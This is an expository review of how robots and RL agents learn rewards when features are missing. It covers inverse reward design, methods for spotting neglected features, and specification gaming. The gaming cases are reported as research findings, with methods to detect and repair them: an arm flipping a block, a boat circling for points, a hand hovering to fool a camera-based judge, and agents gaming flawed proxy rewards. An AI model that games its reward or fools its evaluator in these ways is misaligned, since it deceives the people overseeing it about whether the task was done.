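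In a second study, 12 people corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. Each person used both the standard learner and the new one, and in half of the tasks the robot lacked the relevant feature. The study measured regret, which is how far the features of the robot's motion were from those of the desired motion. The new method had significantly lower regret when the feature was missing (p = 0.001), and the two methods did not differ detectably when it was present (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method, though they did not rate it better at completing the task. This is unsurprising, because the method only stops the robot from spoiling other parts of its behaviour, and a robot with no feature for the cup's angle still cannot learn to hold it upright.

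### A threshold for declaring a feature missing

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) uses low confidence to decide when a feature is missing. If the estimated confidence β is at or above a threshold ε, the robot updates its weights as usual. If β is below ε, the robot treats a feature as missing, asks the person to teach it, adds the new feature with a weight of zero, and then learns from the original push again. The extended version by Bobu and colleagues uses the same rule.

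Neither paper gives a number for the threshold ε. The 2020 paper recommends calibrating it on a few simulated trajectories, because only the relative size of β is meaningful. A higher threshold detects more missing features but also produces more false alarms.

Zurek and colleagues apply the rule to goals. Their robot treats the user's goal as unknown if β is below ε for every goal in its set. To estimate β, they take the user's path so far, add the best way to finish, and calculate how much higher the total cost is than that of the best path from the start. They divide this extra cost by the number of time steps because small errors add up, which would otherwise lower β for any user on a long task.

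### Milli and colleagues' first-order test

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, propose a test that does not require an estimate of β. In their model, a person orders an action and the robot decides whether to obey. The robot finds the weights that make the orders so far most likely (the maximum-likelihood estimate) and takes the best action under them.

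They prove that such a robot obeys a person's first order exactly when some weighting makes that order the best available action. The proof caps the size of the weights at some large number, since otherwise no estimate would be the most likely. If such a weighting exists, scaling it up raises the probability of the order towards 1. The most likely weights must then give the order a probability of at least one half, which makes it the best action under them. If no such weighting exists, the robot cannot choose the ordered action, whatever weights it estimates.

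Suppose someone's first order to the coffee robot is to take the detour. With length as its only feature, the robot's best estimate is v ≈ −0.85, as calculated above. That estimate makes the direct route best, so the robot disobeys and carries the coffee past the laptop. With the closeness feature, many weightings make the detour best, so it obeys.

This gives a way to check the features before trusting the robot's judgement. During a trial period, the robot obeys every order. For each order, it also calculates what it would have done if it had received only that one. If the calculated action matches the order nearly every time, the robot starts acting on its own estimates after the trial. If they often differ, its features are probably incomplete, and it keeps obeying.

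Milli and colleagues simulated this with 10 actions, 10 features and a trial period of ten orders, drawing the feature values and the true weights at random. Higher values of their β mean more random choices, the opposite of the β used here, so their setting of 2 corresponds to 0.5. The robot with the test earned more than the same robot without it when features were missing, and did equally well when none were. With only ten orders, one mismatch lowers the match rate to 90%, which is enough to fail a strict threshold.

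The test tolerates some human error because an order passes if it is best under at least one weighting, however unlikely the order was. The robot also doesn't need to know how careful the person is. Milli and colleagues prove that assuming the wrong β only rescales the maximum-likelihood weights, which doesn't change the action the robot chooses.

This leniency makes the test weak when the robot has many features and few options. With one feature, only two of ten actions can be best, those with the highest and lowest values. With nine features and randomly drawn values, each of the ten actions is best under some weighting. The robot would then pass every time, even if a tenth feature were missing.

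### From poor fit to a missing feature

The inference behind these tests has four premises.

1. No weighting of the robot's features makes the person's choices likely.
2. Apart from random slips, the person's choices follow a stable reward.
3. The robot has the right model of how people choose, including the options they had.
4. The true reward is a weighted sum of features.

If all four hold, the true reward must depend on a feature the robot lacks. The robot can check only the first by calculation.

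People make mistakes, which threatens the second premise, but random mistakes can be distinguished from a missing feature because they leave a different pattern. Bobu and colleagues tested this with two demonstrations. In the first, a real person noisily demonstrated keeping a cup near the table, which the robot had a feature for. This gave a moderately high β and pointed to the right weights. The second was a flawless simulated demonstration of keeping the cup away from someone's body, which the robot had no feature for. It gave the lowest values of β and spread belief almost evenly over all the weights. Repeated choices also help rule out mistakes. A careless person would sometimes take the other routes, so ten detours in ten trips are unlikely to be carelessness.

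Systematic mistakes are harder to rule out. Someone who always picks the middle option out of habit would also take ten detours. Moving the laptop next to the detour would expose that habit, because a person who cared about the laptop would change routes, but the test might miss other habits. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot, in general, reveal both what people want and how they choose actions to get it. A method must therefore assume a model of human behaviour or, as *Supervised Reward Inference* does, learn one from data.

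The third premise fails if the Boltzmann model is wrong, and *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) reports a case where it is. People online chose a path around an obstacle. With one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. Another group had two additional paths on the right, very similar to the first. The Boltzmann model counts these as separate options, so it predicted that only 23% of this group would go left, but 41% did. A robot using that model might infer that people care about some unknown advantage of the left side. The paper's alternative model gives less weight to options that resemble one another. It predicted 47.5%, which did not differ significantly from the observed 41%.

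Replacing the model reduces the problem but does not remove it. The 2020 paper on confidence estimation acknowledges that its method cannot tell a missing feature from a wrong model of choice. According to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), assuming the wrong β only multiplies the learned reward by a constant, but other departures from the model can leave a bias that no number of demonstrations removes. Assuming that people are more rational does not help either. According to *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), a stricter model leaves fewer rewards compatible with the data, which reduces the measurable error but risks a larger error that cannot be measured.

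If the fourth premise is false, the robot may have the right features but combine them incorrectly. On the original table, for example, a curved function of length explains the detour perfectly. So poor fit is a reason to try a more flexible reward before looking for a new feature.

### When a good fit hides a missing feature

A missing feature can also go undetected when a known feature seems to explain the same choices. In the third case of the demonstration study, people were keeping the cup away from their bodies, but from the new starting position, some of their paths also stayed well clear of the laptop. From those paths, the robot inferred with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered. Other people chose paths without regard to the laptop, and these gave low confidence. Pooling all 12 demonstrations brought confidence below the level of a well-explained case, though the laptop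 explanation remained slightly more likely than the others.

The main remedy is to use more varied situations, because two features that are correlated in one room may not be in another. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) proposes a more controlled version, in which the person moves an object while the robot's motion stays fixed. A push usually changes several features at once, but this edit leaves the moved object as the only explanation. For example, the person could move only the laptop, which would show whether it was the reason for the correction.

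Neural networks pose a more general problem because they easily fit small sets of choices. Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental difficulty and again propose collecting more data with more variety. Each input may fit some reward, but eventually no single reward fits them all. It also helps to test a reward on situations not used in training, just as moving the laptop exposed the curved function of length.

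Even a very flexible reward function cannot fit opposite choices in situations that have identical features. Suppose a person lets the robot carry an empty cup over the laptop but not a full one, and the robot cannot sense whether the cup is full. A network of any size must give both cases the same reward, so the person will seem to choose at random. The robot could mistake this for human error, but the pattern would persist no matter how careful the person was.

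Recent work on human error has mostly dealt with features the robot already has. Merker and colleagues, for instance, distinguish features a person neglected from those that don't matter, using the variation across demonstrations and a language model's judgement of what is relevant to the task. *Asking Smarter Questions*, also by Merker and colleagues, likewise assumes that the robot starts with a list of candidate features. If the laptop is not on that list, neither method can identify it as what the person cares about. If the person steers around the laptop, a known feature such as the cup's height could even vary enough to look neglected, and the robot would then ask about height.

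## Features whose importance the training data never showed

A robot can pass the misfit test without learning whether a feature matters. Suppose the person teaches the coffee robot on a bare table and takes the direct route every time. The robot's reward is −length − c × closeness, but with no laptop on the table, closeness is zero on all three routes. Every value of c therefore gives the same excellent fit to the person's choices.

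Then someone puts the laptop back. The direct route is still best if c is below about 0.43, and the detour is best if c is higher. Nothing the person did on the bare table helps the robot decide between them. The same problem arises whenever a feature has the same value for all the options, because a constant cancels out when the robot compares them.

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, use the term "feasible reward set" for all the weights that produce the desired behaviour in a given environment. On the bare table, the set contains every value of c. With the laptop in its original place, it contains every value above 0.43. A third table could give an upper limit. If its short route has length 1.0 and closeness 0.3, and the only alternative has length 1.6 and closeness 0.1, a person whose true c is 2 takes the short route,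 which shows that c is below 3.

An environment has a large feasible set when almost any reward works in it. Designing a reward for such an environment is easy, but a reward that works there reveals little about the true one. In one experiment, 80 people set reward weights for navigation on sets of five grid maps. They finished sooner on maps with larger feasible sets, but their rewards then had higher regret on new maps, meaning that the resulting behaviour fell further short of the best achievable true reward.

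### A written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, apply this reasoning to rewards that designers write by hand. A designer normally has certain situations in mind and checks that the reward works in them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore treat the written reward as evidence about the true reward, and interpret it in the light of the environment the designer had in view. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a given reward if it leads to behaviour with high true reward in that training environment:

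P(written reward | true weights w) = exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here φ̃ is the list of feature totals the robot would collect in the training environment if it followed the written reward, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. Multiplying this probability by the prior probability of w and rescaling gives the robot's belief about the true weights.

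Suppose the designer of the coffee robot wrote a length-only reward, and the robot considers two possible values of c in the true reward, 0 and 2. If she designed her reward for the bare table, every reward she could have written leads to a route with zero closeness. Neither the exponential nor Z(w) then depends on c, so the robot's belief about c does not change.

If the laptop was on the table when she tested the same reward, leaving it out of the reward is evidence that she does not mind coffee near laptops. Suppose she could have written a reward leading to any of the three routes, and β is 5. She would choose the direct route 81% of the time if her true c were 0, but only 0.4% of the time if it were 2. Her choice therefore favors c = 0 over c = 2 by a factor of about 200.

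Calculating Z(w) takes a lot of computation because the robot has to plan its behaviour under every reward the designer could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One uses a random sample of possible rewards. The other treats the written reward as β demonstrations of the behaviour it produces and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on them. A larger β means that the robot treats the designer as more reliable.

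Ratner and colleagues build on this by asking the designer for a separate reward for each environment and combining them as evidence about a single true reward. In their two main studies, with 30 people on grid maps and 60 on a simulated robot arm, writing separate rewards took people 51.4% less time on average than writing one reward for all the environments. The combined reward also had 69.8% less regret in new environments.

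### Lava that appears only at test time

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a grid world called Lavaland, where a robot had to reach a target quickly while avoiding grass and lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, so the designer wrote the reward without having to consider lava. The test map was 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They measured failure as the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

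In the first of the experiment's four versions, the robot has an indicator for each type of terrain, including lava, but no training behaviour depends on the lava weight. In the second, it has two sensors that agree about every cell in training. At test time, one sensor reads lava as the target and the other reads it as grass, so a reward that relies on the first sensor draws the robot towards the lava.

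The other two versions have no lava indicator. The robot observes 50 numbers in each cell, and their averages and spread depend on the terrain. The designer values the target at +1, dirt at +0.1 and grass at −0.2. In one version, she fits a linear reward to 1,000 examples of these three terrains. In the other, she trains a classifier to recognise the three terrains and assigns the values to its output.

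A robot that followed the written reward literally often drove through lava. Inverse reward design reliably avoided lava in the first two versions, and did about as well when the reward was a linear function of the 50 numbers. Every method did much worse with the classifier, because it can only label lava as dirt, grass or target, and a cell labeled as the target appears rewarding.

### Planning for the worst plausible reward

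A robot can treat c as uncertain and still move the coffee near the laptop. Suppose it considers c = −2 and c = 2 equally likely, where the negative value means the person likes the cup near the laptop.

| Route | Reward if c = −2 | Reward if c = 2 | Average | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 0.6 | −2.6 | −1.0 | −2.6 |
| Detour | −1.1 | −1.5 | −1.3 | −1.5 |
| Long way round | −1.8 | −2.2 | −2.0 | −2.2 |

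A robot that maximises the average takes the direct route, as it would if it were sure that c was zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of weights from the robot's belief and choose the trajectory with the best worst case over that sample, which here is the detour. In their tests, taking the worst case separately at each step worked better than taking it once for the whole trajectory. In the whole-trajectory version, a single sampled set of weights has to assign low reward to every type of terrain at once.

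The worst case depends on where each feature's zero is set, which is usually arbitrary. If the designer had measured closeness relative to the direct route, that route would have a closeness of 0 and the other two −0.7. The direct route would then score −1.0 whatever the value of c, while the detour could score as low as −2.7, so the cautious robot would carry the coffee past the keyboard. The method therefore needs a reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three, and the average feature values from training worked best. Using that average makes the robot cautious about departing from what it did in training. For the coffee robot, the average is a closeness of zero, as in the table.

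Such a robot avoids everything unfamiliar, good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would also avoid a giant pot of gold. They expect that using the robot's uncertainty to ask the designer questions will work better.

### Asking the designer to choose between rewards

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to choose those questions. Its example is a program that buys flights for a user, Alice, who would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward until the program picks the best available flight, a $7 nonstop daytime one. Her final reward penalises price and layovers but not overnight flights, because leaving them out never made the program pick the wrong flight. The next time it shops, it buys a cheap overnight flight.

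Inverse reward design can learn from Alice's final reward function only that the $7 flight was the best. In the active version, Alice also compares worse options. She is shown two reward functions, one that would buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would buy an $8 daytime flight. She picks the second, so the program learns that she dislikes flying overnight.

The program chooses the question with the highest expected information gain, meaning the one whose answer should most reduce its uncertainty about the true reward. This favours questions whose answers the program can't predict but Alice can give with confidence. She either picks from a short list of reward functions or sets the weights of a few features while the program holds the others fixed.

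Mindermann and colleagues tested this with simulated designers on flights with 20 features and on a grid with 20 objects. After as few as five questions, short lists led to better rewards than standard inverse reward design, even when the lists were chosen at random. Actively chosen lists did better still. The program could also learn a reward with hundreds of interactions between features, although its questions contained only linear rewards. When the program was built on the false assumption that the true reward was linear, its uncertainty fell but it performed badly.

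Questions of this kind wouldn't help the coffee robot on the bare table, because it takes the same route whatever weight a reward puts on closeness, so the designer has no different routes to choose between. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't infer the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment, and suggest choosing new environments to address this.

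Some theory supports that suggestion. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) considers a learner that can watch someone act in environments the learner chooses. If the learner can freely change the effects of actions, it can recover the reward as fully as is theoretically possible, and the number of environments it needs grows only logarithmically. If it must choose from a fixed set of environments, picking the most informative one each time is close to the best strategy.

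*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) turns the idea into a tool for designers. After each version of the reward, the robot proposes the new environment that should be most informative about the true weights, and the designer revises the reward to work there too. In tests with simulated designers and a simulated car merging into the left lane past other cars and traffic cones, the method led to better rewards than choosing environments at random or choosing the most crowded ones.

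He and Dragan also ran a study with 14 robotics experts. The experts' rewards led to the fewest violations of seven driving rules when the robot chose the scenes. In some of the scenes that the experts rated as the clearest failures, the car broke none of these rules. Several were near-collisions, which would have passed a test that counts crashes.

A method like this could find the laptop problem by proposing a table with a laptop on it. But it can only propose tables that its simulator can generate, so someone must already have thought to include laptops in the simulator.

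### Indifference and neglect

More varied environments don't help if the person isn't paying attention to the feature. In the coffee-cup example from *Robots That Know What to Ask* by Merker and colleagues, for instance, the person may not care about the laptop, or may care but have neglected it while keeping the cup upright.

The method measures how much each feature varies across demonstrations. If someone carries the cup at nearly the same height every time, they are probably controlling its height. They are probably not controlling the distance to the laptop if it varies widely, although the variation alone cannot show why.

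How much variation counts as "wide" depends on the feature. Merker and colleagues therefore simulate 20 demonstrations for every possible combination of features a person might care about. They repeatedly draw ten of these demonstrations and calculate the variance of each feature. This gives two reference distributions of variance per feature, one for simulated people who care about it and one for those who do not.

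The robot then makes its diagnosis as follows.

1. Calculate the variance of each feature across the person's demonstrations.
2. List every possible set of features that the person might not have been controlling. With four features there are 16 such sets.
3. For each set, multiply together the probabilities of the observed variances, taking each from the appropriate reference distribution, and multiply the result by the set's prior probability.
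4. Choose the most probable set.

For example, suppose the observed variation in distance to the laptop is eight times as likely if the person was not controlling that distance as if they were. If the two possibilities started out equally probable, there is now an 89% chance that the person was not controlling it. The multiplication in step 3 assumes that the features vary independently, but Merker and colleagues acknowledge that they are often correlated.

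A feature the person doesn't care about will also vary widely, and asking about the distance to every apple and fork would waste the person's time. So before the diagnosis, OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 reads a description of the task and judges whether each feature matters. It keeps a feature only if a typical person would expect ignoring it to commonly lead to a clearly undesirable outcome, and it drops doubtful features.

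The variance test is designed to detect features the person neglected, and it can miss a feature that had no chance to vary. If the laptop sits at the far end of the table, the cup's distance from it may hardly change, whatever the person cares about. When the reference simulations use the same layout, both distributions predict little variation, and the test can't distinguish them. When the simulations use more varied layouts, the small variation looks like careful control, and the robot would wrongly treat the laptop as well taught.

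Once the robot has found a neglected feature, such as distance to the laptop, it says that it is uncertain how to handle that feature and asks for more demonstrations that focus on it. It then learns from both sets of demonstrations but trusts each for different features. For the original set, it gives the neglected features a low β and the others a high one. It reverses these values for the new set, because someone concentrating on the laptop may be less careful about the angle of the cup.

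### Tests in simulation and with 12 people

In the simulations, a robot arm carried a coffee cup. The true reward depended on the distance to a laptop, the distance to a person, the height above the table and how upright the cup was. The simulated person gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of these features, then up to five that focused on whatever the robot asked about.

Merker and colleagues took the 20 trajectories that the learned reward ranked highest and measured their true reward, on a scale where the gap between the best and worst test trajectories is 1. When the simulated person had ignored one feature, the method beat asking about randomly chosen features in all four cases and came close to a version that was told which feature the person had ignored. When that feature was height, there was little room to improve, because demonstrations that did well on the other three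 features also tended to stay low. The method kept its advantage when the researchers added an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker as distractions for the language model to filter out.

The researchers then asked 12 people to teach a real robot arm by moving it by hand. Each person gave extra demonstrations under three conditions. In one, the robot asked for them without giving any guidance. In another, it first carried out the motion that scored highest under its current reward. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about. The learned reward improved only in the third condition, by 0.021 on the same scale. It got worse by 0.018 when people had no guidance and by 0.016 when they had watched the robot.

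People who watched the robot often misidentified what it had failed to learn, while nearly everyone who heard an explanation reported concentrating on the named feature. The improvement also depended on how the robot used the new demonstrations. It applied the two sets of β values only in the third condition, the only one in which it had grounds for assuming what people were attending to. When the researchers gave all the features equal weight in all the demonstrations, the learned reward in the third condition got worse by 0.017. When they used the two sets of β values in all three conditions, the differences between the conditions were no longer significant. So the explanation helped largely by letting the robot interpret the demonstrations correctly.

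The wording of the request also caused problems. When told that the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some people demonstrated a comfortable working distance and came closer than before, while others kept as far away as they could. The spread in distance was about twice as large as without guidance (0.137 against 0.062).

The study did not test the variance-based diagnosis, because the researchers chose in advance which feature the explanation would name, and it was always the right one. Nor did it test the distinction between indifference and neglect, because everyone knew from the start that all four features mattered, so nobody was indifferent to the laptop. If a robot asks someone who is indifferent to focus on the laptop, they might still move the cup away from it, and the robot would then learn a preference they don't have. Merker and colleagues suggest that the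 robot could first ask whether the feature matters, and request demonstrations only if it does.

### Comparisons in place of new demonstrations

Asking for more demonstrations also means relying again on someone who already found it hard to show everything at once. *Asking Smarter Questions*, the follow-up by Merker and colleagues, replaces these demonstrations with comparisons, in which the robot shows two trajectories and the person picks the better one.

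Robots often start this process from whatever they learned from the demonstrations. If the demonstrations happened to pass close to the laptop, the robot may begin with the belief that people like coffee near laptops, and has to spend its first few questions unlearning it. The follow-up changes the starting belief according to the diagnosis:

- If the demonstrations taught a feature well, the robot keeps what it learned about the weight.
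- If the person neglected a feature, the robot discards what it learned and treats all weights as equally plausible.
- If a feature looks irrelevant, the robot assumes that its weight is near zero. It asks the language model ten times whether the feature matters, and holds the assumption more firmly the more often the answer is no.

The robot then picks the comparison with the highest expected information gain. Since most of its uncertainty is now about the neglected features, it tends to choose pairs of trajectories that differ in them.

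Merker and colleagues simulated two scenes, the coffee table and a kitchen where the arm carries a sharp utensil near a stove and a person. Averaged over 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the new starting belief gave 13.0% more reward than the standard one after five comparisons and 11.3% more after ten. The largest difference in any combination was 30.8%, after four comparisons in the kitchen, when the neglected features were the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

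The robot can also tell the person which feature to focus on when comparing. In the simulations, this sped up learning at first, but when the person had neglected only one feature, performance peaked after a few comparisons and then fell. The simulated person judged by the named feature alone, so the robot could learn from the answers that more distance from the laptop is better, but not how much extra length or tilt the person would accept in return. As the weight on the laptop grew, the other weights shrank, because the method limits their overall size.

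In a study of the coffee scene, another 12 people answered ten comparisons for each of two neglected features. The new starting belief and the explanation each improved the learned reward significantly, and together they improved it the most. People also found the comparisons easier to answer with an explanation and reported a lower workload, but they did not significantly prefer having the explanation. Some wanted to balance all the features themselves.

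Comparisons were much less physically demanding than the demonstrations in the earlier study (3.8 versus 31.7 on a scale of 0 to 100), but overall workload was not significantly lower. These figures come from two separate groups of people.

As in the first study, the researchers gave the robot the correct diagnosis. They also simulated the neglect, since participants gave no demonstrations of their own. In the simulations, the robot had to make its own diagnosis, and its mistakes carried over into its starting belief. If it wrongly flagged a feature that the demonstrations had taught well, it discarded a good estimate and performed worse until it had learned a new one from the comparisons.

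### Features that are not on the list

None of these methods can discover a feature that the robot cannot compute. Suppose the coffee robot has only a length feature. However uncertain it is about the weight on length, every weight that explains the direct route on the bare table treats length as a cost. When the laptop appears, the direct route is still the best under all of those weights, so even worst-case planning sends the coffee past the keyboard. The variance test can't flag the laptop either, because the robot has no distances from which to calculate a variance.

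Merker and colleagues start from a list of candidate features, which may come from a designer, a learning algorithm or a language model. The filter can remove features from that list but can't add any. It keeps the features a typical person would consider necessary, so it could remove one that matters a great deal to a particular person, and the robot would then never ask about it.

The versions of Lavaland without a lava indicator are a partial exception. The designer had not thought of lava, but the 50 numbers from each cell were different for lava, so some linear rewards penalised it. Inverse reward design only had to treat those rewards as possible. The classifier discarded much of that difference, and the results were worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a similar warning about describing each cell by its red, green and blue colour values. A robot could see the lava, but probably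 no weighted sum of the three values would come close to the true reward.

In practice, a designer adds a feature to the list by hand after seeing the robot do something wrong. He and Dragan explain how to reuse the earlier rewards then. For each reward the designer has written, the robot works out the behaviour it produced in the environments she was considering and measures the new feature in that behaviour. It then repeats the inference with one more weight to estimate. For the coffee robot, length-only rewards that the designer wrote for bare tables would give no evidence about the new weight on closeness, but a length-only reward that she had tested with a laptop on the table would be evidence that the weight is small.

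## Specification gaming as evidence of a missing feature

When an agent games its reward function, it produces an outcome that the function scores at least as high as the one the designers wanted. The failure is therefore useful data, and it can point to a missing feature that nobody had listed as a candidate.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, counted only when the arm was not touching the block. Stacking is difficult, so the arm flipped the red block upside down instead, which raised the bottom face just as well.

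Suppose both blocks are one unit tall and start three units apart.

| Outcome for the red block | Height of bottom face | Height of top face | Distance from blue block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left alone | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Flipped over | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Stacked on the blue block | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Upright on some other object | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Any reward that depends only on the height of the block's bottom face gives the flipped block and the stacked block the same score. People prefer the stacked block, so this one pair of outcomes proves that a feature is missing.

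Krakovna and colleagues name two criteria that the reward lacked. Requiring the top face to be above the bottom face rules out the flip, but the arm could still earn full reward by setting the red block on another object. Requiring the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block rules that out too.

The boat-racing game Coast Runners is less clear-cut, because the fault could be a wrong weight or a missing feature. The designers wanted the agent to finish the race quickly, and they gave it extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track. It learned to go round in circles, hitting the same blocks. Suppose each hit earns 1 point, a boat that finishes hits 20 blocks, and a boat that circles hits 60. If the reward also has a bonus for finishing, any bonus above 40 makes finishing the better choice, so the fault is that the bonus was set too low. If hits are the only feature, finishing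 is a missing feature, because a positive weight on hits favours circling and a negative weight favours never leaving the start.

Krakovna and colleagues blame the extra reward. It is an example of reward shaping, which guides learning towards a goal instead of measuring whether the agent reached it. Shaping is safe if it is potential-based, meaning that at each step the agent earns the change in some measure of progress (with a small correction if later rewards count for less). A boat that circles would then lose on the way back whatever it gained on the way out.

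In a third case, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. If a real robot couldn't slide like that, the designer would need to repair the simulator rather than add a feature for lifting the feet.

### Telling the causes apart

A designer who has caught an agent gaming its reward can look for the cause in five steps.

1. **Compare the scores.** Change the gamed trajectory as little as possible, so that the unwanted behaviour disappears, and score both versions. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* recommends this as a test for loopholes. If the changed version scores higher, the reward already favours what people want, and the agent has failed to learn it.
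2. **Check the simulator.** Ask whether the gamed trajectory could happen in the real task. In the Atari game Riverraid, Pan and colleagues found agents exploiting a bug that held their plane still while the game carried on, which earned them reward for surviving without shooting.
3. **Check the measurements.** Compare the recorded feature values with what actually happened. In another case from Krakovna and colleagues, a person judged through a camera whether a robot hand had grasped an object, and the hand learned to hover between the object and the camera. The repair is a better view.
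4. **Compare the features.** If the gamed and intended trajectories have identical feature values, a feature is missing.
5. **Try other weights.** If the values differ, look for weights that rank this pair correctly, along with every comparison people have already made. If such weights exist, a wrong weight is the simplest explanation. If none do, a feature is missing or the reward combines its features in the wrong way.

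The earlier comparisons matter in step 5 because some weighting will always fit a single pair whose features differ. The steps don't distinguish a missing feature from one that accurately measures the wrong thing, such as average speed when the designer wanted short commutes.

### Nine flawed rewards

Pan and colleagues deliberately wrote nine flawed rewards to see which ones agents would game. Besides misweighting, they describe ontological faults, where the proxy uses a different measure for the same concept, and scope faults, where the proxy measures too small an area. For example, a city that monitors speed only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

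They trained agents of different sizes on each proxy. The largest had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Kind | True reward fell in larger agents? | Sudden change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
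| Traffic | Uses speed in place of commuting time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID policy | Penalises health costs too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID policy | Leaves out political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
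| Blood glucose | Uses health risk in place of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

Only one of the four misweighted rewards led to gaming, compared with four of the other five proxies. Nine hand-made examples can't establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense, since an agent with a small penalty for changing lanes still has some reason to avoid it. Misweighting can still do harm, though. Larger agents did no worse on the misweighted Riverraid reward, but longer training eventually lowered the true reward.

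In four of the five cases, the true reward dropped sharply once agents passed a certain size. Smaller traffic agents merged onto the highway and slowed the other cars slightly, while larger ones stopped on the slip road and never merged. A designer who had tested only the smaller agents would have seen no trend to extrapolate from. Checking the correlation between the proxy and the true reward would have given little warning either, because it stayed positive in most of the tasks, even for fully trained agents.

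Pan and colleagues then tried to detect gaming without using the true reward. They chose a fairly small agent with acceptable performance and measured how differently it would have acted in the situations another agent encountered. They used this measure to classify 74 agents, 38 of which one of the researchers had labelled problematic.

A good detector scores problematic agents higher than acceptable ones, and guessing ranks half of all such pairs correctly. On the COVID task, the average difference in actions ranked 45% or 60% of pairs correctly, depending on the formula, while the range of the differences ranked 88% correctly. In traffic at a bottleneck, the average did better than the range (89% against 74%). Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. Even a reliable detector of this type would flag any unfamiliar behaviour, including an improvement, and wouldn't show which feature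 was missing.

### Tuning the reward by trial and error

Most designers respond to bad behaviour by adjusting the reward and training again. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, and 92% had designed their latest reward this way.

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with training or research experience in the field design a reward for Hungry Thirsty, a small grid world where the agent should spend as little time hungry as possible but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 when the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise expresses the goal exactly, so no feature was missing, but 53% submitted a reward whose best policy failed in at least some layouts of the food and water. Under one participant's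 reward, the best policy was to stand at the water and drink forever.

The weights caused the endless drinking, although an observer could easily take it for a sign of a missing feature. Most participants had rated how good each state was on its own, without working out how much reward the agent could collect by staying there.

The participants also fitted their rewards to particular algorithms. Booth and colleagues looked at the 22 people who had tried several rewards and whose final choice worked at least in the easiest layouts. Fifteen of them (68%) had discarded a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment, the researchers ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents learned from them. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again, the correlation between the two rankings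 was only 0.07, where 1 means identical.

Tuning weights by trial and error can hide a missing feature. The designer may find weights that stop one agent from gaming the reward, even though a different algorithm, or the same one trained for longer, would still find the exploit. Directly scoring the gamed and intended trajectories avoids this problem because the scores don't depend on how the agent learns.

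### Checks on the reward itself

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* proposes eight sanity checks and applies them to rewards from 19 publications, ten of them in detail. Four of the checks identify definite faults:

- shaping that may change which policy is best
- rankings that people disagree with
- a tolerance for risk that people would not accept
- loopholes that show up in trained behaviour.

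The other four are grounds for suspicion: missing attributes, attributes that count the same thing twice, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the problem.

A designer can look for missing attributes by comparing the reward function with a list of relevant attributes made independently of it. For driving, the paper lists progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the world outside the car. This check can't find an attribute that is also missing from the list.

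The check on risk tolerance finds the chance of success, p, at which the reward is indifferent between setting out and staying parked:

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

Here G is the total reward for a trip. If a successful trip earns 10, staying parked earns 0 and a crash earns −50, then p is 5/6, so the reward favours driving even if almost one trip in six ends in a crash. Of the nine published rewards that allowed this calculation, the strictest would favour driving even for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the paper's estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. These rewards did include collisions, so the check exposed wrong weights rather than a missing feature.

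Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn the comparison of rankings into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

score = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs that only the reward ties, and Y₀ is the number that only the person ties. The score is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. Potential-based shaping doesn't change the score, as long as the options in each pair start from the same situations.

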